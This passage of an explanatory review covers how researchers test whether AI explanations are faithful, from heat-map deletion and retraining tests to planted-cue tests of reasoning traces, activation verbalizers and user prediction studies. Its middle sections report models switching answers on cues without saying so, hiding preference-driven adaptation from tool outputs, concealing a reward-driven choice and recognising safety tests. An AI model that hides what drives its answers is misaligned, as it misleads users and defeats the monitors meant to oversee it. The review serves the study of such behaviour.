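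A review with its key words cut out may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it handled the full review. A softer version of the test blanks words at random. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, which runs from 0 to 1. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes each word with that probability. It then calculates

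Soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_kept) / D₀

Soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D₀

where each D is the distance between the model's output probabilities for the altered text and for the full text, and D₀ is that distance when every word is blank. High values are good for both.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in this version. Suppose two methods rank three words in the same order, but one scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the sufficiency test, the first method keeps 2.4 words on average and the second keeps 0.6. The first will probably do better because the model receives more of the text.

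Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. They tested the corrected measures on the language models Llama and Mistral. Their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

### The best map depends on the replacement value

Black is only one of the possible replacements for a removed pixel, and the choice matters even for a model with two inputs. Suppose

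f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5

so the output is 8. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b seems more important. But lowering each input by one unit reduces the output by 3 for a and by 1 for b, so a seems more important. The deletion scores reverse in the same way:

| How the test "removes" an input | Output if a goes first | Output if b goes first | Better order |
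|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 5, then 0 (average 2.5) | 3, then 0 (average 1.5) | b, then a |
| Lowers it by one unit | 5, then 4 (average 4.5) | 7, then 4 (average 5.5) | a, then b |

The plain gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so it does better on the second test. Gradient times input is 3 for a and 5 for b, so it does better on the first. Both methods are right about the model, but they measure different things, and the replacement value determines which one scores better.

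Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for models that add up weighted inputs, which methods get the best possible deletion score depends on how the test changes the inputs. When the test replaces inputs with zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible score. When it adds random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad do.

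They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels with noise, a single colour, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, or versions of the image that kept only some of its fine or coarse detail. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement, and the same happened with a different type of network. Someone promoting one method could therefore choose a replacement that favours it.

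The ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of the score came from images very unlike normal photographs. The test therefore mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal to the network.

Picard and colleagues argue that the values used to replace a region of an image should remove the information in that region and keep the image realistic. They measured removal by how far the network's output scores fell, and realism by how close the altered image's activations were to those of the nearest ordinary image. None of the existing replacement values they tested met both criteria, and filling the gap with a computer-generated background didn't solve the problem. They propose designing a replacement image for each network that produces activations close to zero near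 the end of the network. This improves the trade-off, but the scores still depend on the tester's choice of replacement.

### Retraining after removal

A test called *ROAR* (remove and retrain) deals with unrealistic images by making them part of the training data. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, a program removes the top t% of pixels from the training images, using the heat maps to choose them, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The result is the loss of accuracy:

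ROAR(t) = accuracy with original images − accuracy after removing the top t% and retraining

A large loss suggests that the map found the informative pixels. Because the new classifier has seen many images with gaps, the gaps alone are less likely to confuse it.

However, the new classifier is a different model from the one the map was meant to explain. If a tester removed the snow from the photographs of wolves and huskies and retrained, the new classifier could learn to recognise the animals instead, and accuracy might hardly fall. A map that faithfully highlighted the snow would then get a poor score. ROAR is better at testing whether pixels contain useful information than at testing whether a particular model used it.

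### Does a map have to land on the right object?

Some researchers measure *localization*, which is how well a heat map overlaps with a region an expert has outlined. This is easy for lay people to understand, since a map of a brain scan seems better if it highlights the tumour. But the test doesn't check which parts of the image the model used.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied this difference on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They trained one network in the usual way to recognise three types of tumour. They trained a second with an extra goal: when a scan was flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should change in the same way. Then they measured localization and faithfulness separately:

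| Measure | Usual training | With the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel lies inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's total heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps overlapped better with the tumours, but the three faithfulness measures disagreed. Even for the better network, the map's hottest pixel was outside the tumour in nearly two thirds of scans, although the network named the tumour type correctly about 95% of the time. The network may have used other clues in the scans, which a faithful map would then have to highlight. Earlier researchers had shown that the tumour types in this collection can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain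 a scan shows.

The study doesn't show that the extra goal made the maps less faithful. The changes in the insertion and deletion scores are about as large as the variation between groups of patients, and Akter and colleagues tried only one data set, one type of network and one attribution method.

A larger comparison found that some methods located objects very well but barely reflected the model. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) applied nine measures to 15 methods, using three collections of photographs and two classifiers. Guided Backpropagation's hottest pixel fell on the object in about 84% of cases. But when the researchers asked it to explain a different class, the map was almost identical (a similarity of 0.98), and its attributions had approximately zero correlation with the actual drops in the model's output. Binder and colleagues had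 found that the same method did well when they covered parts of the image, so two tests of "faithfulness" can also disagree.

Kavak and Wachinger mainly tested whether image generators improve Integrated Gradients. The standard method fades a photograph in from black, while newer versions use a generator to produce the images in between. They kept each generated starting image but replaced the generator's in-between images with a straight fade from it to the photograph. For one generator, the straight fade was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other, it was better in 10 and worse in 13. The generated in-between images therefore gave no consistent advantage.

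Kavak and Wachinger got the best results with a much simpler method, averaging straight fades from 16 images of random noise. It ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. But the correlation between its attributions and the drops in the model's output was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. All the removal tests used the average colour of the training images as the replacement value. Given what Picard and colleagues found, a different value could change the ranking.

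### Models whose reasons are known

Researchers can avoid choosing a replacement value by planting a cue in the data themselves. They build a data set in which only that cue predicts the label, train a model on it, and check whether the explanation points to the cue. In the audioLIME experiment, the planted cue was the drums that always accompanied the guitar.

Yona and Greenfeld also used this approach with handwritten digits. They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the pictures. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both were right 99% of the time. For the same picture, a faithful method should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation did so in the examples shown in the paper. An edge detector would fail because it would draw the same outlines for both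 networks.

Such a test depends on how well the researchers know what the model uses. Yona and Greenfeld knew which maps were correct because a network could be highly accurate only by using the right object. But their network for paired photographs was right only about 77% of the time, so it may not always have used the photograph that determined the label. Planting a cue also doesn't reveal which part of it a network uses. The network might recognise the espresso by the cup, the colour of the coffee or the saucer, and a map that highlighted any of these would look correct even if the network used another.

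The larger problem is that most models in use have no planted cue. A medical classifier may combine hundreds of weak clues that nobody has listed, and a method that finds a rectangle next to a digit may still miss them. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the correct map is normally unknown.

### What a pass establishes

*GeoXplain* (2026) uses heat maps to explain the forecasts of an AI weather model. The maps lost their pattern completely once the whole model was randomized. The paper treats passing this test as necessary for a trustworthy map, but not as proof that the map is scientifically valid.

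The program that produced the lender's income rule would pass the scrambling test, because it would fit a different rule if a tester replaced the lender's formula with random decisions. The income rule would still give the wrong reason for the real lender's decisions. Changing the applicants' incomes exposes the error, but only if someone thinks to run that test.

Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. They also cite a proof that no method can have all the properties on a short list of reasonable ones. They therefore want researchers to publish each heat map with the assumptions behind it, including the starting point it uses and how it represents a missing input.

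A removal test gives more direct evidence about a single decision. If covering the snow with grey makes the "wolf" score drop sharply, the snow probably mattered in that photograph. The test can't show whether the classifier responded to the snow's colour, brightness or texture. It also can't show what viewers will conclude from a heat map that marks the snow in red. To find that out, researchers have to test people, for example by asking them to predict the model's other decisions.

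## How do researchers test whether a written explanation reflects the model?

To test a written explanation, researchers plant a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, or they measure whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. They can test a heat map by covering the parts of the input it marks and running the model again, but a written explanation may cite a principle or a step of reasoning, which can't be covered. Verbalizers, which describe a model's activations in sentences, need separate tests because they can produce sensible descriptions that reveal nothing about the model.

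### Planting a cue

A planted-cue test starts with a question that the model answers correctly, for example with A. The researchers ask the question again and add a cue that favours a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model now answers C, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is

Acknowledgment rate = switches where the explanation acknowledges the cue's influence / all switches to the cued answer

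If the model changes its answer on 40 questions and mentions the professor's influence on 10 of them, the rate is 25%. Questions where the model kept its original answer don't count, because the cue may have had no effect there.

In *CRoS* (2026), the researchers use only wrong cues on questions that the model otherwise gets right, so that they don't mistake its ordinary errors for the effect of the cue. They also ask open-ended questions, because a model that guesses among four options will sometimes pick the cued answer by luck.

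*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the bias.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They used six kinds of cue, including other people's opinions and answers hidden in data attached to the question. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the cues that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the cue were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still be incomplete.

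Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the cue 53.9% of the time when it was another person's opinion, but only 35.5% of the time when it was an appeal to consistency with an earlier answer.

The most relevant result for lay users is that a keyword search found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the cue. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but answers are normally much shorter than traces and would leave out many things anyway.

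These rates may not apply to helpful cues. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful cues 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### The score depends on the marker

Somebody has to decide whether a trace acknowledges the cue. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had three systems mark the same 10,276 traces, all from cases in which a model had switched to the cued answer:

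| Marking system | Traces marked faithful | Traces marked faithful when the cue was someone's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The keyword search accepts any mention of the cue, while Claude had to judge whether the cue was a reason for the answer. For example, a trace might begin "The professor suggested C, but let me work it out" and then argue for C on other grounds. It mentions the professor, but a reader would conclude that the professor's opinion made no difference. When the cue was an opinion, the panel system accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only 2 that the panel system rejected.

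The choice of marker can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel system and seventh under Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the panel system and 74.8% under Claude, compared with 39% in Anthropic's experiment. The experiments also used different prompts and versions of the model, so the higher figures are not evidence that models' explanations have become more faithful since 2025.

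### Cues that the user didn't type

An AI assistant with access to its user's emails, notes or browsing history can adapt its answers to what it finds there. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether reasoning traces disclose this adaptation. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative.

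The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's emails. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it. A trace passed only if it stated an intention to adapt the answer to the user, so a passing mention of the user's politics was not enough. They then calculated

Undisclosed adoption = F × (1 − V)

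where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and V is the share of those answers whose trace states the intention. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and 30 of those 50 traces say so, F is 0.5, V is 0.6 and undisclosed adoption is 0.2, or 20 answers in 100.

All 15 models stated the intention less often when the cue came from a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference in V between messages and tools ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them state the intention more often.

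An answer can also match the user's preference by coincidence, in which case there is no intention to disclose in the trace. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But answers followed the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, so some coincidences probably remain. If models ignored cues from tools more often, this could explain part of the difference.

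### Is it unfaithful to leave out a cue?

Every explanation leaves something out, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-cue tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They ran such a test on three small models, and it marked at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on the rejected traces. One replaces the whole trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget a single reasoning step. If the model's answer then changes, that step probably reflects something the model used.

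For the smaller of two Llama models, at least half of the rejected traces that the researchers could examine contained a step that passed the forgetting test. The rates were much lower for a Gemma model. The researchers also found that a cue can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions the cue. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for C, which then leads it to answer C.

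Such a trace contains a real step towards the answer but leaves out what prompted it. That omission may be acceptable to a student who wants to check the argument. But the trace would be of little use to the loan applicant from the earlier example if her postcode had prompted the model's argument about her income.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models write several explanations for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the cue. With 16 attempts, the Gemma model reached almost 90% for the professor's opinion, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the cue was in data attached to the question or consisted of black squares next to the answers. The researchers take the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that the explanations were merely incomplete. But any model that occasionally mentions a cue will probably do so at least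 once in 16 attempts. If it does so 14% of the time, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁶ ≈ 0.91

A user normally gets one explanation, and in this example it would leave out the cue 86% of the time.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Planted-cue tests work only if models follow the cues. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that the tests will become less informative as models improve and stop following cues. Models still sometimes follow simple ones. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) found that all 11 models they tested, including GPT-5.5, sometimes followed simple cues without mentioning them. The models rarely did this when they had to write out their working to decode the cue.

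Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. It applies their working definition, that a faithful explanation helps people predict what the model does with similar inputs, in four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual, in this case a similar patient from the same medical records.
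3. A second language model, the *predictor*, guesses what the first model will answer for the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers for the new patient, and the researchers check both guesses.

The score is called *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A score of 1 means that every prediction is correct with the explanations, 0 means that the explanations don't help, and a negative score means that they make the predictions worse. Dividing by the possible gain makes scores easier to compare, because a 5-point rise removes half of the errors if accuracy starts at 90% but only a tenth if it starts at 50%.

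The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results across five predictors. In most of the data sets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two facts. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, but NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so even the best explanations removed only about a third of the errors.

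Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even so, a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, more than twice the measured 35.6%. Results also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again choosing the option that killed the men. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on. Claude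 Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Unlike that case, most of the misleading explanations don't look like hidden bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts.

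All the predictors were language models, so these scores don't measure how much a lay reader would learn. A language model may extract a rule from a dense paragraph that a person would skim or misunderstand.

### Could an outsider explain the answer as well?

A plausible explanation may help a predictor even if its writer knew nothing about how the model reached its answer. To check this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

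| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with an outsider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations improved predictions more than outsiders' explanations did. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the predictive value seems to come from information that an outsider can also supply, such as which symptoms usually matter in heart disease.

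Other evidence for self-knowledge is weaker than it first looked. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. The model saw some examples and then sorted new sentences, apparently by using its own activations. But a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues made the grouping unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common group. These results don't account for the advantage in the table, because the task did not involve explaining decisions.

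An explanation can have a perfect NSG without describing the model's calculation. "The postcode decides" perfectly predicts the decisions of both the lender from the earlier example and the rival that ignores income, but it describes only the rival's calculation.

Researchers also can't use the score to assess an explanation when the predictor needs no help. If the model always answers arithmetic questions correctly and the predictor knows the correct answers, the predictor is 100% accurate with or without explanations, and the formula becomes 0/0. NSG therefore can't show whether a model calculated 5! or had memorised the answer, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out.

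### Do verbalizers describe the model or the text?

Suppose a model reads a text about the United States. A verbalizer, which is itself a language model, then receives the first model's activations and the question "What is the country's currency?" If it answers "dollar", it may have found the currency in the activations, or it could have detected only that the text was about the United States and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

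Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this shortcut. By *privileged information* they mean information that is available from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. They compared two kinds of verbalizer with an ordinary language model that received only the text and the question. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the shares of correct answers were:

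| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, a verbalizer that needs no such training | 38% | 27% |
| Language model with the text only | 64% | 68% |

The model without activations matched or beat both verbalizers, so researchers can't use these questions to tell whether the verbalizers used only the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as good as LIT's for most kinds of fact, so a verbalizer could in practice recover the text from the activations and answer from that.

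In a further test, researchers made sure that the verbalizer and the model it was describing had learned different facts. The descriptions often reflected what the verbalizer had learned.

### Checks on Natural Language Autoencoders

The main evidence on Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate activations into text descriptions and back, comes from their developers. Li and colleagues did not test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined what kinds of false claims the descriptions make about the input text.

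Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. For example, a description produced from a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Nobody has a similar reference to check claims about the model's reasoning against. Invented details that fit the theme are also the errors that lay readers are least likely to notice.

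Another approach is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They then converted the old and new descriptions into activations and used the difference between them, Δ, to change the model's own activation, h:

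new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the overall size of the activation, and α sets the strength of the change. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This suggests the description captured something that affected the rhyme. But because the new description contained the word "mouse", the edit may have made that word more likely without changing any plan for the line.

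A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and changed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. Their edit did not include the answer they wanted, so this result is better evidence that the description identified a cause of the model's choice.

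The developers also checked whether descriptions can reveal that a model has recognised a safety test as a test. The descriptions suggested this more often for tests than for ordinary conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A verbalizer could produce both results by recovering the text and judging whether it looked like a test itself. It is harder to explain in this way why the descriptions also changed as expected when the researchers altered the model's activations directly.

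### How far can anyone rely on an activation oracle?

Researchers can test activation oracles, the verbalizers that answer questions, by asking about a secret that doesn't appear in the text. They train a model to give hints about a word, such as "blue", without writing it, and then ask the oracle to name the word. The oracle can't succeed just by recovering the text, as the verbalizers in Li and colleagues' comparison could have done.

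*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words. The oracles were correct 17% to 65% of the time, so they did obtain information from the activations. But nothing in an answer indicates whether it is correct, and the oracles' own confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not help identify the correct answers. For the model hiding "blue", one oracle rated both a correct answer and a wrong one 100.

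Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. It gave the correct answer a confidence of 75% and the wrong one 10%. Giving the oracle all 20 possible words and having it score each one worked best, and more than doubled accuracy in the best case. This works for a game with a fixed list of words, but a borrower who wants to know why a model refused her a loan usually can't list every possible reason.

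Oracles can also miss information that is there. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected an oracle to become better at finding a hidden word if they trained it on activations from a model that was hiding that word. Instead it became worse:

| Oracle's training data | Named the exact word |
|---|---|
| Activations from the original model, which had no secret | 94% |
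| Activations from a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| Activations from a model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models that gave helpful hints; the differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret. The hidden word was still detectable in the oracle's activations, so the oracle had the information but did not include it in its answer. Presumably it had learned to ignore something that was present throughout its training. If an oracle's answer leaves out a reason for a decision, that is only weak evidence that the reason played no part.

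## Do explanations help lay people predict what a model will do?

Researchers test what people learn from explanations by asking them to predict the model's output on new cases, with and without explanations. Unlike tests that compare an explanation with the model, these experiments measure the explanation's effect on the reader. If people predict better with explanations, they have learned something about the model. The improvement is small in most experiments and depends heavily on the task.

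### How the experiment works

In a *forward* test, participants study examples of the model's decisions and then predict its decisions on new inputs. In a *counterfactual* test, they see one input and the model's decision, then predict what the model will do after a change to the input. Martens and colleagues asked lay people a counterfactual question about changing two facts in a credit decision.

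Both tests measure understanding better than a questionnaire does, because researchers can check a person's predictions against the model. A borrower may feel that she understands her refusal letter, and say so on a questionnaire, but still wrongly predict whether a neighbour with a higher income would get the loan.

People can often predict a model's answers well without understanding the model. Suppose a model names the animal correctly in 90% of photographs. A participant could name each animal herself, assume that the model agrees, and be right about 90% of the time. Researchers can reduce this strategy's score to about 50% by choosing photographs so that the model is wrong about half of them.

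An explanation can also reveal the prediction that people are asked to guess. A LIME display, for example, often includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that three earlier studies tested people on the same cases that the explanations described. Participants in such a study can score well by reading the answer from the explanation.

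### When people can see the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested models simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, they showed 3,800 lay people a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments by adding up weighted facts. Some participants saw a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the weights. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment, so the groups differed almost only in how the model was presented.

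In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. Those who had a model guessed its price for each apartment, saw its actual output, and then gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. People who could see two weights predicted the model best, while those who could see eight did worse than people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people.

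Predicting the model's output better did not lead people to use the model better. People who saw a model with two visible weights followed its price estimates no more closely than people who saw one with eight hidden weights, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments had one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prices were far too high. People who saw the weights had the information to notice this, but for the apartment with three bathrooms, they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see them. In a later experiment, this difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout. The weights had probably drawn people's attention away from the apartment itself.

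### Explaining models that nobody can read

When a model has two visible weights, a participant can predict its output by simple arithmetic. Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks, which participants cannot predict this way. One network predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were not a fully lay audience.

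For the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the network's output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that students could not succeed by guessing the true answer. Before the explanations, students were right about 71% of the time for incomes and 63% for reviews. The explanations changed their accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

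| Explanation | Incomes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Most similar stored example | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Steps that would reverse the decision | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's effect on the income task was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, similar examples also helped significantly in the counterfactual test (+9.5 points). That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

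Individual cases show why an explanation may or may not help. The network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed the rating mostly to "funny" and "moment". The edited review kept both words, so students could infer that the rating would stay positive, as it did. In another case, the anchor for a positive rating was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced it with "teary", and the anchor gave no information about what the network would do without "bittersweet". The rating turned negative, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were correct.

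Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. These ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly improve students' predictions. A company that chose explanations by customer ratings could easily pick one that doesn't help customers predict what its model will do.

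### Predicting an image classifier from heat maps

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for the examples, but never for the photograph they were asked about.

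People with heat maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). Both scores are low, since the network was wrong about 8 of the 14 photographs and always predicting an error would have scored 57.1%. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases. Across all groups, they predicted its correct detections 79.4% of the time, its false alarms 46.9% of the time and its misses 36.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion gives slightly different figures for the errors, but those are also below 50%.

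The heat maps had a much larger effect on what people *believed* the network used. Participants listed the features they thought mattered. With heat maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without them. Contrast and lighting may also affect a network, but a heat map can't highlight them because they are properties of the whole image. The maps may therefore have drawn attention away from real causes of the network's errors.

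*HIVE* (2021), by Kim and colleagues, deals with guessing in another way. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 experiments, describes one of its tasks. Participants saw a photograph and four possible answers, each with its own heat map. The answers had labels such as "class 1" instead of names, so recognising the bird didn't help. Participants did better than random guessing overall, but this is a weak standard because only the heat maps distinguished the answers.

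Kim and colleagues tested four explanation methods on nearly 1,000 people. Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the model was wrong, and the explanations did not differ enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Two of the four methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, classify a photograph by comparing its parts with stored image parts called *prototypes*. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE tested such methods unfairly because it sorted the prototypes by class and hid the scores that show how strongly each one matched, so participants could not follow the model's own procedure. The paper proposes an alternative test. Its objection does not affect the results for Grad-CAM, another of the four methods.

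### Do automatic scores identify the useful explanations?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked 1,150 participants to predict an image classifier's answers in three situations, each of which required them to learn something different. According to Müller, heat maps helped when the classifier relied on a misleading cue and when it correctly distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf, but not when it often confused two similar species of fox.

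The maps for the foxes probably looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong. If the maps highlight the muzzle for both species, a viewer learns where the evidence is but not which features of the muzzle favour one species over the other.

Colin and colleagues also tested maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the classifier. People predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately with these maps than with no map. The real maps therefore helped because they contained information about the classifier, not simply because they gave people something to look at.

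The study also examined whether automatic scores, such as those from deletion tests, identify the methods that help people most. Müller lists it among four studies in which scores for faithfulness to the model diverged from results with human users. The fox example suggests one reason. If covering the muzzle sharply lowered the classifier's score, the map would do well on a deletion test, but it could still be useless for predicting which fox the classifier will name. Researchers can use automatic scores to reject maps that don't reflect the model, but not to establish that people will learn anything from the remaining maps.

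### When heat maps help

At least 62% of the 68 experiments in Müller's review used lay participants. Of the 47 experiments that compared heat maps with no heat maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages total more than 100% because an experiment can find a benefit in one condition and none in another. Only about half of all 68 experiments reported statistical analyses, so some of the benefits may be due to chance.

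The pattern is clearer when the results are grouped by what people were trying to do:

| Task | Did heat maps help? |
|---|---|
| Find out that a model relies on a misleading cue | Usually |
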